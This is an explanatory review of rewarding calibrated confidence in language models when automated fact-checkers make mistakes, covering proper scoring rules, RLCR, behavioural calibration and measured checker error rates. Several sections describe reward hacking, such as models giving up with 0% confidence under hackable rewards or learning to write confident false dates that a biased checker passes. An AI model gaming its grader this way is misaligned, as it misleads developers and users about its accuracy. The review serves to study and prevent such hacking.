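# Rewarding honest confidence from AI models when the grader makes mistakes

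## Stated confidence, scoring rules and graders that err

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often state false claims as confidently as true ones. One remedy is to train the model to give, beside each claim, a reliable estimate of the chance that the claim is correct. Suppose a model writes that a certain bridge opened in 1932 and adds "90% sure". An automated fact-checker, typically a second language model with access to search results, marks the claim true or false. A formula then calculates a reward from the 90% and the mark. The reward is high if the checker marked the claim true and low if it marked it false, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that receive high rewards. If the checker is wrong about the bridge, the reward is wrong as well. Over many thousands of claims, the model may then learn to predict how the checker will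 mark a claim instead of whether the claim is true.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, built a system of nearly this kind. Their models write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer, a fact-checking model scores each sentence against Wikipedia pages or search results, and the reward depends on how well the two numbers agree. Zhang and colleagues call the checker an "oracle". In one of their two training methods, the checker was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and human annotators double-checked its work. The other method needs scores during training, where GPT-4o would have cost too much, so a copy of the model being trained did the checking. These models were fairly small, with eight or nine billion parameters, and a checker like that can certainly be wrong.

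### Learning from marks

In reinforcement learning, a model writes something and receives a reward, and the training program makes well-rewarded text more probable without showing the model what it should have written. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of a widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in four steps. The model writes several answers to the same question. A grader gives each answer a reward. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. It then changes the model's parameters slightly, so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, the grader's verdict is not differentiable in the model's parameters, so training can use only the rewards of sampled answers.

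Developers grade mathematics and programming answers with answer keys and test suites. Biographies, medical questions and history usually have no answer key, so developers use fact-checkers instead. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a typical reward based on a fact-checking tool called VeriScore. The tool splits an answer into single claims and checks each against retrieved evidence, and the reward is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Extra terms for detail and relevance stop the model from getting a perfect score with one safe sentence.

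The simplest reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Even with a 1% chance, guessing would score higher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a grader gives only 0 or 1, and gives 0 for abstaining, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained far more often and made many fewer errors.

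A 0/1 reward ignores any confidence the model writes in words or digits. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, the point with which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) begins its case against correctness-only training. A wrong answer earns the same reward at 10% confidence as at 100%, so the reward does nothing to correct an inflated number. If the confidence is instead the probability with which the model picks each option, the reward inflates it, because the model is right most often when it always picks the most likely option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that models trained on such a reward will be overconfident.

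### Proper scoring rules

A reward can train a model's stated confidence only if it depends on that confidence. A scoring rule is a formula that computes a score from a stated probability and an outcome. It is proper if no other probability scores better on average than the one the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other probability scores worse. The idea comes from weather forecasting. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and John McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the condition for being proper.

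Some authors write scores as penalties. Written as a reward, so that higher is better, which is the convention of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the Brier score is −(q − a)². Here q is the stated confidence, and a is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not. Let p be the chance that the claim is correct, given the information the model has. With probability p the reward is −(1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is −q². The average is

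−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain q, so the model's report does not affect it. The term before it is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. Honest reporting is therefore the unique best policy, even though the reward formula uses outcomes rather than p.

The logarithmic score is ln q if the claim is correct and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Its average is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this average with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The table gives average rewards for a claim with p = 0.7. The last column uses a rule that many people would think of first, a penalty equal to the absolute difference between q and a.

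| Stated confidence q | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.611 | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.765 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | −0.30 |

Plain distance is improper because it rewards the model for rounding 70% up to 100%. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both highest, on average, when the model says 70%, but the Brier penalty for a wrong claim never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues tried all three and got the best calibration from the logarithmic score. The Brier score is also quite flat around its peak. A model that says 90% when it should say 70% loses an average of 0.04 per claim, so a fairly small distortion elsewhere in the reward can outweigh the incentive to be honest.

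### Calibration and informativeness

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. But a model that is right 70% of the time overall can write "70%" beside every claim and be perfectly calibrated, even though this doesn't help a reader decide which claims to doubt. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds with a "climatological" forecaster, who ignores current conditions and always issues the long-run distribution. The standard graphical check did not distinguish this forecaster from an ideal one. They conclude that a good forecast should be as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while remaining calibrated.

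Proper scoring rules reward a model for stating higher confidence in the claims it is more likely to get right. Suppose half of a model's claims are easy, with a 0.9 probability of being correct, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.5. Writing 70% for every claim earns an average Brier score of −0.21. Writing 90% for the easy claims and 50% for the hard ones earns a better score, −0.17. Both policies are calibrated, but only the second helps a reader decide which claims to look up.

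The usual summary of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the claims into bins by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims:

ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 60 claims, of which 48 are correct, and 60% confidence in another 40, of which 24 are correct. Its accuracy is 80% in the first group and 60% in the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A model that always states its average accuracy has an ECE of zero, so a second measure is needed to show how well stated confidence separates correct claims from incorrect ones.

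Damani and colleagues report both kinds of measure for a seven-billion-parameter model that they trained on correctness alone, using HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. The trained model was right 63% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37. These numbers add up to one, as they would if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. The second measure, the probability that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one (counting ties as half), was 0.50, which fits that reading and is no better than guessing. Training lowered the ECE from 0.53 but raised accuracy by more, from about 40%, which suggests that stated confidence also rose. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

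### When the mark is not the truth

The arithmetic above assumes a grader that is always right. If the grader can make mistakes, the truth and the mark need separate letters. The truth, a, is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not. The mark, z, is 1 if the grader marks the claim correct and 0 if it does not. Given what the model knows, p is the probability that the claim is true (a = 1), and m is the probability that it is marked true (z = 1). The stated confidence, q, is whatever the model writes down, and it need not equal p or m.

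Take an invented batch of 100 graded claims.

| | Marked true (z = 1) | Marked false (z = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (a = 1) | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong (a = 0) | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The false-positive rate, e0, is the share of wrong claims that the grader passes, here 12 out of 30, or 0.4. The false-negative rate, e1, is the share of correct claims that it fails, here 7 out of 70, or 0.1. If a model has no information about a claim except that it belongs to this batch, p is 0.70 and m is 0.75.

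Youden's index, J = 1 − e0 − e1, measures how well the grader separates correct claims from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one no better than chance, and negative for one that passes wrong claims more readily than correct ones. In the batch above, J is 0.5, although the grader agrees with the truth on 81 claims out of 100. Raw agreement makes a grader look better than it is when most claims are correct. A grader that passed every claim in this batch without checking would agree with the truth on 70 of them, but its J would be 0.

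Two rates fully describe a grader only if its errors are class-conditional, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the claim is right or wrong. Errors are item-dependent if the chance also varies with the question, topic or wording. Suppose 15 of the 30 wrong claims are about people's lives and 15 are about chemistry. A class-conditional grader with e0 = 0.4 would be expected to pass 6 of each. A grader that passed 10 of the wrong claims about people's lives and 2 of those about chemistry would have the same overall rate, but it would be five times as likely to pass a wrong claim about somebody's life as one about chemistry.

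There is good reason to expect the second sort. Rad and colleagues warn that AI-produced marks can have systematic biases as well as random noise, and that error rates may drift as the model changes. Models also control the length of their answers, and Kalai and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that language-model graders sometimes pass long answers that are wrong.

### Strategic learners

A strategic learner is a model that training moves towards whatever behaviour scores highest, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Suppose a checker tends to pass claims that contain an exact date. The model writes eight versions of a claim, and three happen to contain a date and a high confidence. Those three get above-average rewards, so the update makes similar text slightly more probable, and the next round starts from the updated model. After enough rounds, the model routinely writes dates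 with high confidence, including false dates. It can learn this without representing the checker or forming a plan. Rad and colleagues show that in a simplified model of GRPO, the probabilities of different kinds of answer follow the equation biologists use for competing types in a population, and they liken the process to natural selection.

In the same analysis, selection can only amplify what the model already writes occasionally, so a trick that would raise the reward cannot spread if it never appears in a sample. This offers little protection for stated confidence, because it is a number of one to three digits and a model trying out answers will produce most of the plausible values.

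Training has already led models to dishonest optima of this kind, even when the grades were reliable. Under the Brier score alone, an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, the highest possible score, while an honest attempt with p = 0.7 averages −0.21. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can arise on practical datasets when the rewards for the answer and the confidence are badly matched. It can happen even though the scoring rule is strictly proper and the stated confidence is accurate, because propriety only ensures that accurate confidence scores best for a given answer, and the model also chooses the answer.

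A proper scoring rule moves q towards the probability of whatever event it scores, but propriety also doesn't determine which event that is. When a fact-checker supplies the marks, the event is z. Which rewards still make q = p the best report when z can differ from a?

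## Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Suppose for now that the grader never makes mistakes. Even then, a scoring rule alone lets the model earn a perfect score with an answer it knows is wrong, so developers also reward correct answers. That reward must be large enough to make honest effort worthwhile, and a short calculation shows how large.

### Correctness plus the Brier score

In July 2025 Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model receives one point for a correct answer, plus the Brier score of its stated confidence:

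R = a − (q − a)².

A correct answer at 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong answer at the same confidence earns −0.64. On average the first term is worth p, and the average Brier score is −(q − p)² − p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

Reporting q = p removes the second term and leaves p², the highest average score an answer can earn. Suppose the model has two candidate answers, one with a 0.6 chance of being right and the other with 0.3. With honest confidence they earn 0.36 and 0.09 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

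Under the p² formula, a model gains 0.17 in expected reward by raising its chance of being right from 0.8 to 0.9, but only 0.03 by raising it from 0.1 to 0.2. Both improvements would gain 0.1 under a correctness-only reward, so RLCR gives a model less reason than that reward does to get better at questions it usually gets wrong.

### Results in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. They had removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions and both in another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then gave its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A program counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference answer exactly.

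| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better, giving a correct answer higher confidence than an incorrect one 69% of the time, against 50% after correctness-only training. The separate confidence model in the third row did almost as well on HotpotQA, but it requires training and running a second seven-billion-parameter network.

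The six other datasets cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. RLCR's calibration error on them was 0.21, less than half that of correctness-only training but still large. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the instruction to analyze uncertainty. When the experimenters asked the correctness-only model to write the same analysis, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

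A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy hardly changed (72.9% against 72.7%). Damani and colleagues had found that mistakes by the automatic marker could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. A program can mark these almost perfectly, but few factual questions can be marked as reliably.

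Later work has found drawbacks that the first experiments barely showed. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained the same Qwen model on problems from the same mathematics collection and measured 54.8% accuracy with RLCR against 56.9% with correctness alone. The gap was wider with a model from the Llama family, at 52.1% against 59.5%. Lee and Lee were promoting a rival method. Their result doesn't contradict the p² calculation, which describes the best policy and not how quickly training reaches it. The weak reward for improvement on hard questions may partly explain the lower accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that models trained with RLCR also use only a handful of distinct numbers to state their confidence, so right and wrong answers often share the same one.

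### When a wrong answer pays

Tan and colleagues worked out which combined rewards are safe from confidence reward hacking, where a deliberately wrong answer pays. They describe a reward by two functions: f(q) is what a correct answer earns at confidence q, and g(q) is what a wrong answer earns. A scheme is non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- **Interpretability.** As q rises, f rises and g falls, so confidence pays on correct answers and costs on wrong ones.
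- **Proper scoring.** For every p, the average reward p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q) is highest at q = p and nowhere else.
- **Best effort.** The average reward for an honest report, p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), rises with p, so a better answer always earns more.

The third condition holds if, as confidence approaches 0%, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. At the honest report, a tiny change in q makes no difference to the average reward, so the slope of the honest reward with respect to p is f(p) − g(p). By the first condition, this gap is smallest near zero confidence.

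Brier-k gives one point for a correct answer plus k times the Brier score. Near zero confidence, a correct answer scores 1 − k and a wrong one scores 0, so the scheme is safe only for k up to 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest safe value. With k = 2, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right scores 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with a 40% chance of being right would average −0.08 for an honest attempt, but could get 0 by writing nonsense at 0% confidence.

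The logarithmic score fails more badly. With a bonus of one point for correctness, a correct answer earns 1 + ln q, which falls without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed bonus can make the scheme safe. An honest report under the one-point bonus averages p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is below zero for any p under about 0.65. A developer can repair the scheme by shrinking the logarithmic term and keeping stated confidence away from 0% and 100%.

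Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards on four datasets. The table gives accuracy on their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR (Brier-1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
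| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under Brier-2, the model kept 84% of its normal accuracy on easy questions but only 46% on hard ones. This fits the calculation that giving up increases the reward only when the chance of success is low. Models trained on the hackable rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both Brier-2 and the logarithmic reward reduced accuracy to almost zero.

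A hackable reward can also look harmless. On the original HotpotQA, with no paragraphs missing, the same two rewards lowered accuracy by about one point or less. Damani and colleagues' logarithmic variant similarly reached 59.5% on HotpotQA with no sign of hacking, but scored 0% on an artificial guessing game in which high confidence was rarely justified. Tan and colleagues warn that a developer may not notice the problem if overall accuracy rises during training while the model gives up on the hardest questions.

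"Unknown" at 0% confidence is sometimes an acceptable answer, but nobody chose the point at which the model gives up, which is a side effect of the reward formula. The model gives up when its chance of being right is below 50% under Brier-2, or below about 65% under the logarithmic reward.

### Averaging over penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating this point in the instructions as a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. This approach is called behavioural calibration because it scores a model by when the model chooses to answer.

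Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried this directly, by putting a random threshold in each training prompt. But the model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

They then had the model state a confidence q and left the abstaining to a fixed rule: the answer counts if q is at least t, and otherwise the model abstains. They also rescaled the rewards to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. For any given t this leaves the best choice unchanged, but it keeps the penalty from growing without limit as t approaches 1. Finally they averaged the reward over all thresholds between 0 and 1:

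- For thresholds up to q, the model answers and earns 2a − 1. This part contributes q(2a − 1).
- For thresholds above q, the model abstains and earns 2t − 1. The integral of 2t − 1 from q to 1 is q − q².

The sum is 2aq − q². Because a is either 0 or 1, this equals a − (q − a)², the RLCR reward.

The derivation shows why misreporting confidence lowers the model's expected score. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right but writes 90%. For every threshold t between 0.7 and 0.9, the rule then makes it answer when it should abstain, which lowers its expected score by 2(t − 0.7). Averaged over all thresholds, the loss is 0.04, the same as the expected Brier penalty for this exaggeration. Understating confidence also lowers the expected score, because the model then abstains at thresholds where it should answer.

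A developer can weight the thresholds unequally, and the score stays strictly proper as long as every threshold gets some weight. A developer who expects cautious users can therefore put more weight on high thresholds without creating an incentive for dishonesty. Tan and colleagues also prove that, if their three conditions allow ties, every reward that meets them is a weighted average of this kind plus a fixed amount that depends on whether the answer is correct, and is no larger for wrong answers than for correct ones.

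Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, correctness-only training gave 36.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.56 (on a smoothed version of the measure), while the averaged reward gave 39.5% and 0.18. They then tested the same model on SimpleQA without further training, and its calibration error was 0.46, against 0.82 for the model before any training. They present this as evidence that calibration carries over to new subjects, but the model answered only about 6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 must be almost entirely overconfidence.

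### Confidence for each sentence

With only one confidence number for a whole biography or proof, a reader can't tell which part to check. Wu and colleagues also had their model attach a confidence to each step of a solution. They had a mark only for the final answer, so to use it they had to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying them hides errors. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% overall, which is reasonable for a solution that is probably wrong, but no single step looks doubtful. If the lowest step confidence is used instead, the model can give a low overall confidence only by giving at least one step a low confidence. This method had a lower calibration error for individual steps (0.26 against 0.31).

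Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in LoVeC, where a checker rates every sentence on the same scale from 0 to 10 as the model's confidence. With both numbers divided by ten, the reward is built on the average over sentences of

z ln q + (1 − z) ln(1 − q).

Here z is a rating between 0 and 1 rather than a true-or-false mark. A sentence that gets a person's birthplace right but the year wrong receives a middling rating. The average score is highest when q equals the rating the model should expect, so a confidence of 5 can mean either that a sentence is half right or that it is equally likely to be entirely right or entirely wrong.

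The reward also fails the best-effort test. In Zhang and colleagues' printed code, a sentence can get up to 31.6 points for well-matched confidence but at most 1.5 for being true. A completely false sentence with confidence 0 gets the full 31.6. A sentence that has a 70% chance of being entirely true, and is otherwise entirely false, averages about 28.6 when the model honestly gives its confidence as 7. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of hacking and found none, as the answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before. Their training included a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which may have kept false sentences with confidence 0 rare.

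The ratings all come from language models that read retrieved documents:

| Stage | Source of the ratings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training with GRPO | A frozen copy of the model in training (Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B) | Top ten Google results for the topic |
| Training on preference pairs | GPT-4o | Top ten Google results for the topic |
| Testing | GPT-4o | Google results or Wikipedia pages, depending on the dataset |

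Each preference pair consists of two copies of the same text. In the preferred copy, the confidence after each sentence is the rating given by the checker, GPT-4o, and in the other copy it is a different number chosen at random. Training on these pairs teaches the model to reproduce GPT-4o's rating, whether or not that rating is right.

GPT-4o also supplied the ratings for the tests, so the published calibration errors measure agreement with GPT-4o. On fixed texts about topics from the training collection, the Llama model trained on preference pairs had an error of 5.0%. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama rate its own sentences for the pairs instead, the error rose to 9.8%, still measured against GPT-4o. Some of that difference may come from Llama's mistakes as a checker, and some may come from the first model having learned from the same checker that tested it.

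To check GPT-4o's ratings against human judgment, two annotators rated 312 sentences using the same instructions. The rank correlation between GPT-4o and the annotators' average was 0.88, close to the 0.91 between the two annotators. The comparison did not cover the smaller models that supplied the ratings for GRPO. Rank correlation also measures only how similarly two raters order the sentences, so it would hardly change if GPT-4o rated every sentence somewhat too generously.

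## How automated fact-checkers go wrong

Most automated fact-checkers for long answers split the answer into individual claims, search for evidence on each one, and have a language model compare the claim with the evidence. An error at any step can lead to a wrong mark, and the mark alone doesn't show which step failed.

FActScore, published in 2023, made this design popular by splitting biographies into short facts and checking each one against Wikipedia. SAFE, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, used Google searches instead. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or contradict. Developers still use these tools and newer ones based on them, such as MedScore, which applies FActScore's method to medical answers.

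### One sentence through the pipeline

Take an invented sentence: "The Orrin Bridge opened in 1932 and is still the longest bridge in the county." Suppose the date is right, but a longer bridge opened in the county in 2009. A good checker would accept the date and reject the claim about length.

Suppose a sentence names a bridge, gives its opening date and says it is the longest in its county. The splitting step should produce two claims that each make sense alone. If it leaves the sentence whole, the checker may mark both halves true because a page confirms the opening date. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that checkers pass compound claims in this way on evidence for only part of them. If the step instead produces "It is the longest bridge", the checker no longer has the bridge's name or the county. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that aggressive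 splitting strips context like this. Such faults may be fairly rare. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, 11 of 120 split passages had a problem, most often a slight change of meaning, and correcting the splits hardly changed the scores.

Even with these faults, splitting an answer into claims seems to work better than judging it whole. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write five versions of the reference answer to each of 100 questions, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts altered. A perfect checker's scores would fall steadily as errors were added, giving a correlation of −1. Methods that compared single claims with the reference answer reached −0.82 to −0.87, while six language models that scored whole answers reached only −0.62 to −0.74. The experiments date from 2025 or earlier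 and used models that are now old, so the gap may have narrowed. They also gave every checker the correct answer, so none had to search for it.

A search for the bridge could turn up a different Orrin Bridge that opened in 1958, and the checker would then mark the correct date false. It could also turn up a 2005 guidebook that calls the bridge the county's longest, and the checker would then pass the false claim. *R2VC* (2026) lists outdated evidence and pages about a namesake among retrieval failures, along with useful passages that rank too low to help. These failures make checkers less accurate. When *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) replaced retrieved documents with evidence chosen by human annotators, the accuracy of language-model checkers rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

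Searching more pages can also make a fact-checker less accurate. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a nine-billion-parameter model on 293 claims, first with small collections of relevant passages and then with all of Wikipedia or a large web archive. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points with the larger collections. Among the Wikipedia claims, the model correctly judged 101 of the 128 that Wikipedia settles, whether it used the small collection or all of Wikipedia. But of the 65 that annotators had labelled "not enough information", the number it got right fell from 49 to 14. The full Wikipedia contained pages on the same subjects, and the model nearly always treated them as proof that the claim was true or false.

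Suppose the search finds one page giving the Orrin Bridge's length as 310 metres and another giving the newer bridge's length as 420. The checker still has to compare the numbers, and Pavlíček and colleagues found that their model sometimes declined to do a step of arithmetic. With the small collections, 34 claims that annotators had judged true or false were labelled "not enough information", although the model had complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of the 33, and rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overrode it on the other 18. One rule looked for reporting verbs such as "said" and mistook the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" for one. Another claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model correctly rejected this in its reasoning but gave "supported" as its verdict, and a rule changed the verdict to an abstention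 because the two contradicted each other.

### Error rates of real checkers

Tests on LLM-AggreFact provide a checker's false-positive rate e0 and false-negative rate e1. The benchmark combines eleven datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. Its leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Youden's index J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a checker with 80% balanced accuracy has a J of 0.6.

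The table compares two checkers. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested GPT-4-turbo on the collection's validation claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested a checker of the same name, which combines the verdicts of three models, on the collection's test claims.

| Claims | GPT-4-turbo e0 | e1 | J | GauntletScore e0 | e1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all datasets | 34.1% | 12.1% | 0.54 | 22.8% | 18.1% | 0.59 |
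| News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 71.2% | 2.2% | 0.27 | 42.1% | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 46.9% | 31.5% | 0.22 | 40.5% | 39.5% | 0.20 |
| Wikipedia sentences (WiCE) | 25.6% | 14.8% | 0.60 | 7.3% | 28.8% | 0.64 |
| Steps in a model's reasoning (REVEAL) | 16.1% | 7.5% | 0.76 | 14.7% | 4.0% | 0.81 |

Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but the best single model on the public leaderboard in November 2026 had almost the same average, so a J of about 0.59 is a fair estimate of the state of the art on this task. Given 70 correct and 30 wrong claims, a checker with GauntletScore's average error rates would pass about 64, including 7 wrong ones, and reject about 36, including 13 correct ones. A model trained on these marks would often lose reward for being confident in correct claims.

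Accuracy varies widely around these averages. On experts' questions, both checkers are only slightly better than chance, and the leading systems all have a balanced accuracy of around 60%. Some of this may be due to the human labels, which Godbole and Jia warn can be inaccurate or ambiguous. The tests also supply the right document and measure only how well a checker judges whether it supports the claim, so they don't cover mistakes in splitting and searching, or whether the document itself is true.

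### Errors that follow topic, wording and source

Some errors look random. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent their model the same 293 requests twice, with settings meant to make its output repeatable, 20 verdicts changed. Eleven of those went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but these changes nearly cancelled out, so the number of correct verdicts changed by only one on each of the three datasets.

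Different models fail on the same claims far more often than chance would predict. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models from eight families identical evidence for 215 claims that annotators had judged true or false. On average, the models wrongly answered "not enough information" 22% of the time. If these failures had been independent, seven or more models would be expected to fail together on fewer than one claim. They did so on 26, while no model failed on 76 others. The experimenters did not check whether the evidence for those 26 claims was complete, so the models may share a weakness or may have lacked the same passages. Either way, the chance of an error depends heavily on the claim, and a second checker would often repeat the first one's mistake.

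Checkers' errors also depend on how closely a claim's wording matches the source document. Godbole and Jia measured how many of a claim's two-word sequences also appear in the source. In summaries and long answers, the five checkers they studied caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap, such as a sentence copied almost exactly but with one detail changed. They also rejected correct claims more often when the wording differed more from the source's. Some checkers read long documents in pieces, and they tend to reject a claim that combines facts from distant parts of a document, because no single piece supports the whole claim.

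Because of such patterns, a checker can score two equally accurate models differently. Godbole and Jia studied six models' summaries of media interviews. Human annotators judged between 18.6% and 20.4% of each model's claims to be unsupported. GPT-4-turbo estimated the rate at 6.3% for one model and 12.7% for another, and its labels showed statistically significant differences between 5 of the 15 pairs of models, while the human labels showed none. A smaller checker, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, had almost the same balanced accuracy on these summaries but overestimated the rates, at 30% to 36%. A checker's error rates measured on one model's writing may therefore be wrong for another's.

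### Checking claims from real answers

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built JSFactCheckBench, a test of 1,913 claims that is closer to the job a checker does during training. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven language models. Another model split the answers into claims. Three professional annotators judged every claim against up to ten web pages from approved sites, such as those of government offices, newspapers and listed companies.

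The annotators also recorded how each claim relates to the question. If someone asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, the false claim "it normally incurs a fee" is a direct answer, while a remark about hospital charges is supplementary. About a quarter of the claims are direct answers and nearly two thirds are supplementary.

Six models then acted as checkers, labelling 1,738 claims as supported, refuted or not settled by the evidence. Four were open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the others were OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The accuracy columns in the table come from a test where the checker saw the page the annotators had relied on. The last three columns use macro-F1, which scores each label from 0 to 1 based on missed claims and false alarms, and averages the three scores so that the rare label "refuted" counts as much as the others.

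| Checker | Accuracy, all claims | Direct answers | Supplementary claims | Macro-F1, key passage | Macro-F1, one page | Macro-F1, up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
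| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |

All six models were less accurate at checking direct answers than supplementary claims, by 4 to 12 points, though the gap was statistically significant for only three of them. The two groups of claims have nearly the same mix of labels, so that doesn't explain the gap. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy but was worse on direct answers than three of the other models. In training, a reward averaged over all claims would come mostly from supplementary ones, and the checker's marks would be least reliable for the claim the reader asked about.

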